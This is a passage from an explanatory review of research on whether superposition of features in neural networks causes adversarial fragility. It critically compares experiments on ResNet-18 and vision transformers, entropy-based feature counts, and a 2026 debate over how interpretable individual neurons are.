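Gorton and Lewis applied this to four ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, one with standard training and three with adversarial training at L2 limits of 1, 3 and 5. When each reconstruction could use the same number of features, the more robust networks had lower error. They infer that adversarial training reduced superposition. But a robust network's outputs might vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlapped.

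Even with a perfect measurement, the experiment would not show that superposition makes these networks fragile, because it changed robustness and looked for an effect on superposition. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in a real network and look for an effect on robustness.

They also counted active features during attacks. In the network's last stage, a multi-step attack raised the average number from 126 to 351, as we would expect if attackers exploit interference among many features. The fast gradient sign attack raised it only to 128. But an autoencoder fitted to ordinary images might need more features to describe any unfamiliar output, whether or not interference caused it.

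Stevinson and colleagues changed superposition in image classifiers, but only just before the final class scores, where they added a layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 neurons to vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects. In one example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two neurons and 0.16 with ten. Geometry alone explains some of this difference, because a successful attack has few possible directions in a layer with two neurons.

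The accuracy figures matter more for the question of cause. The attack had an L∞ limit of 2/255.

| Neurons in the added layer | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images rose with the width of the layer, while accuracy under attack hardly changed. Of the images that a network classified correctly before the attack, it still classified about 20% correctly under attack with two neurons in the layer, and about 15% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that fragility is not just a result of low capacity. But the same figures are evidence against superposition in this layer as the main cause, since removing most of it should have made the networks clearly more robust. Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible,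 because the experiment did not control it there.

### Adversarial training can increase the number of features

If superposition causes fragility, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that this is not always true. They also use sparse autoencoders, but they count features by how evenly the layer's activity is spread among them. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity, the effective number of features is

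F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

If 200 features are equally active, F is 200. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the known amount of superposition.

Adversarial training could increase F while improving robustness on simple tasks and in networks with plenty of capacity, but it reduced F on harder tasks or in smaller networks. The experiments covered several types of network, including ResNet-18, and image datasets from MNIST to CIFAR-10.

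These results contradict the claim that more superposition always means less robustness. They do not rule out interference as a cause, because F counts features but doesn't measure how much harm their overlaps do. If F is smaller than the number of neurons, the features need not overlap. In Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, too, adversarial training often increased robustness more than expected from the drop in features per neuron.

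### Interference or useful patterns?

Interference lets an attacker raise the network's reading for "deer" by slightly activating hundreds of unrelated features. The perturbation therefore need not contain anything typical of deer, as it would if it used the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. The weakness comes from how the network encodes its features, so a wider network that detected the same features could be robust.

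The relabelling experiment seems to support the explanation based on useful patterns, because a new network learned from the perturbations to classify ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. In the example with 400 features, the most efficient attack also strengthens the target feature directly, and that part makes up about a fifth of the perturbation's squared length. A new network could learn from that part even if interference was the main reason the original network was fooled.

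A better test would split each perturbation into a part that directly strengthens the target class's features and a part that acts through interference. Researchers could then train a new network on each part, with shifted labels. If interference is the main cause, the second part should fool the original network, but the new network trained on it should learn little about real images. If non-robust features are the main cause, the first part should account for most of the fooling and most of what a new network can learn about real images. Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Stevinson and colleagues ran this test, which would require a reliable list of a network's features.

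Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that the two explanations are compatible because adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features. The paper's toy model had 30 strong features, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training dropped all the weak features and no others at all four levels of sparsity, including two at which standard training kept all 100 features.

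The design made this result very likely. According to the paper's formulas, the attack was large enough to erase all the weak features in a typical input at once. Also, the network only had to reconstruct its input, so the weak features, unlike non-robust features, did not predict a class.

### Is superposition necessary, and how common is it?

Some models are fragile without superposition. The linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s outputs a single score and has no hidden layer to store features in, yet it misclassified almost every image under the attack. Stevinson and colleagues accordingly claim only that superposition is sufficient for fragility, not necessary.

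Researchers also dispute how much superposition real networks have. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the standard evidence for it. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier with neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this to problems with the network's architecture and weak tools for studying it. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions learned broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

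The essay, a working hypothesis, also covers the language model Qwen3-32B. It counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these outputs have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In a technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise found that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do. Lewis co-wrote both the companion and the 2025 paper on superposition and adversarial examples.

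Other researchers have reached mixed conclusions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a language model's output at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that, across 23 open models, larger ones needed more neurons for each word or word fragment, but a smaller share of their total. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch.

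Cammarata's claim matters for the superposition explanation because networks that rarely pack unrelated features together give an attacker less arbitrary overlap to exploit. But a neuron with one main job can still respond weakly to many other things, and the attack in the 400-feature example uses only weak responses. The essay notes that its percentages depend on how such responses are counted.

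Some overlap is also unavoidable, even when individual neurons are easy to interpret. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18 calculates scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 values, so the class directions cannot all be perpendicular. Attacking the redesigned versions of InceptionV1 would be a more direct test. If they are as easy to fool as the original, the mixing of unrelated features in single neurons cannot be the cause.
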